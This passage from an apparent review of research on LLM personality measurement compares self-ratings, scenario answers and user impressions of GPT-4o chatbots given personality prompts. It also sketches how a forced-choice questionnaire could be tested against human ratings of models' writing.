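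The gap persisted with items written for chatbots, so human trait vocabulary can't be the whole cause. The rating scale could still contribute, because the study used the same one throughout. The models also answered 60 scenario questions, each with four possible replies, on the same 12 topics as the 240 statements. Their ranking on the scenarios was unrelated to their ranking on the ratings (average correlation −0.07), so results from one format may not hold in another.

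At least one of the two formats must therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, and the ratings have already done badly when compared with it. That comparison didn't include the scenarios, which could do better or just as badly. All the data are public, so anyone could correlate the scenario scores with the human ratings, though having only five scenarios per topic would limit the precision.

### Users' impressions of designed chatbots

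Developers who give a chatbot a personality want users to notice it. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 500 people each talked to a different chatbot built on GPT-4o and then rated its personality. Each chatbot combined one of 100 personality prompts with one of five tasks: a job interview, public service problems, social support, travel planning or tutoring. Each prompt contained five adjectives for the high or low end of one Big Five trait.

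The chatbots rated themselves on three questionnaires, whose scores agreed with one another at 0.85 on average. The scores agreed much less with users' ratings, at 0.58 for agreeableness and below 0.5 for the other four traits. They were also only weakly related to how good users found the interaction.

Part of the reason is that some traits were more visible than others. The following table, calculated from the published averages, shows how many points higher, on a five-point scale, users rated chatbots designed to be high on a trait than those designed to be low on it.

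| Trait | Average gap over five tasks | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.42 | 1.77 (travel planning) | 2.67 (tutoring) |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 | 0.57 (social support) | 1.60 (travel planning) |
| Extraversion | 0.73 | 0.30 (job interview, tutoring) | 1.44 (public service) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.59 | −0.04 (social support) | 1.40 (travel planning) |
| Openness | 0.47 | 0.13 (tutoring) | 0.73 (travel planning) |

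Users noticed disagreeable chatbots at once, but a disorganised chatbot was obvious only when it planned a trip, not when it comforted someone. The questionnaires did not include the task, and the chatbots based their ratings on the personality description in their prompt. These ratings mostly show that GPT-4o understood its instructions, which may also be why the three questionnaires agreed so well.

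The study is more useful than the others for judging the effect of format because users answered a 15-item questionnaire on a five-point scale, and the chatbots answered the same one along with two others. The gap appeared even though users and chatbots shared a format, so a mismatch between formats cannot be its only cause.

The size of the gap is less certain, because only one user rated each chatbot. If a single user's rating had a reliability of 0.45, even perfect self-ratings could not correlate with it above √0.45, or 0.67, and the correlation of 0.58 for agreeableness would be close to that maximum. Ratings from several users per chatbot would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the users.

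### What a test of forced choice would need

None of these four studies gave models a forced-choice personality questionnaire. Of the two main forced-choice studies, Li and colleagues compared the format with ratings and Okada and colleagues compared it with assigned personas, so neither shows whether forced-choice scores match what models write in ordinary use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* mentions forced choice only as one design that could help separate the effect of the format from that of the trait being measured. Resistance to a fake-good instruction doesn't show that scores match ordinary writing either.

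The closest evidence concerns values rather than personality. In Chetvergov and colleagues' exploratory results, ratings and forced choices were about equally close to free-text answers. When people faked their answers, forced choice predicted outcomes better than ratings did, so any advantage of forced choice in models would probably depend on how much flattering answers distort their ratings.

The 25-model study already has most of the material for a direct test. A researcher could match its statements for desirability, ask the same models to choose between them in both orders, and correlate the choices with the existing human ratings of the models' replies. Counted choices are ipsative, meaning they show only how a model's traits compare with each other. For a fair comparison, the researcher would also have to subtract each model's average over the five scales from its self-ratings and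 from the human ratings.

Twenty-five models would be enough to detect only a large difference between formats. In that study, the difference between correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 with the same self-ratings was barely significant (p = 0.04). Detecting a true correlation of 0.40 between behaviour and scores from even one format would take about 50 models.
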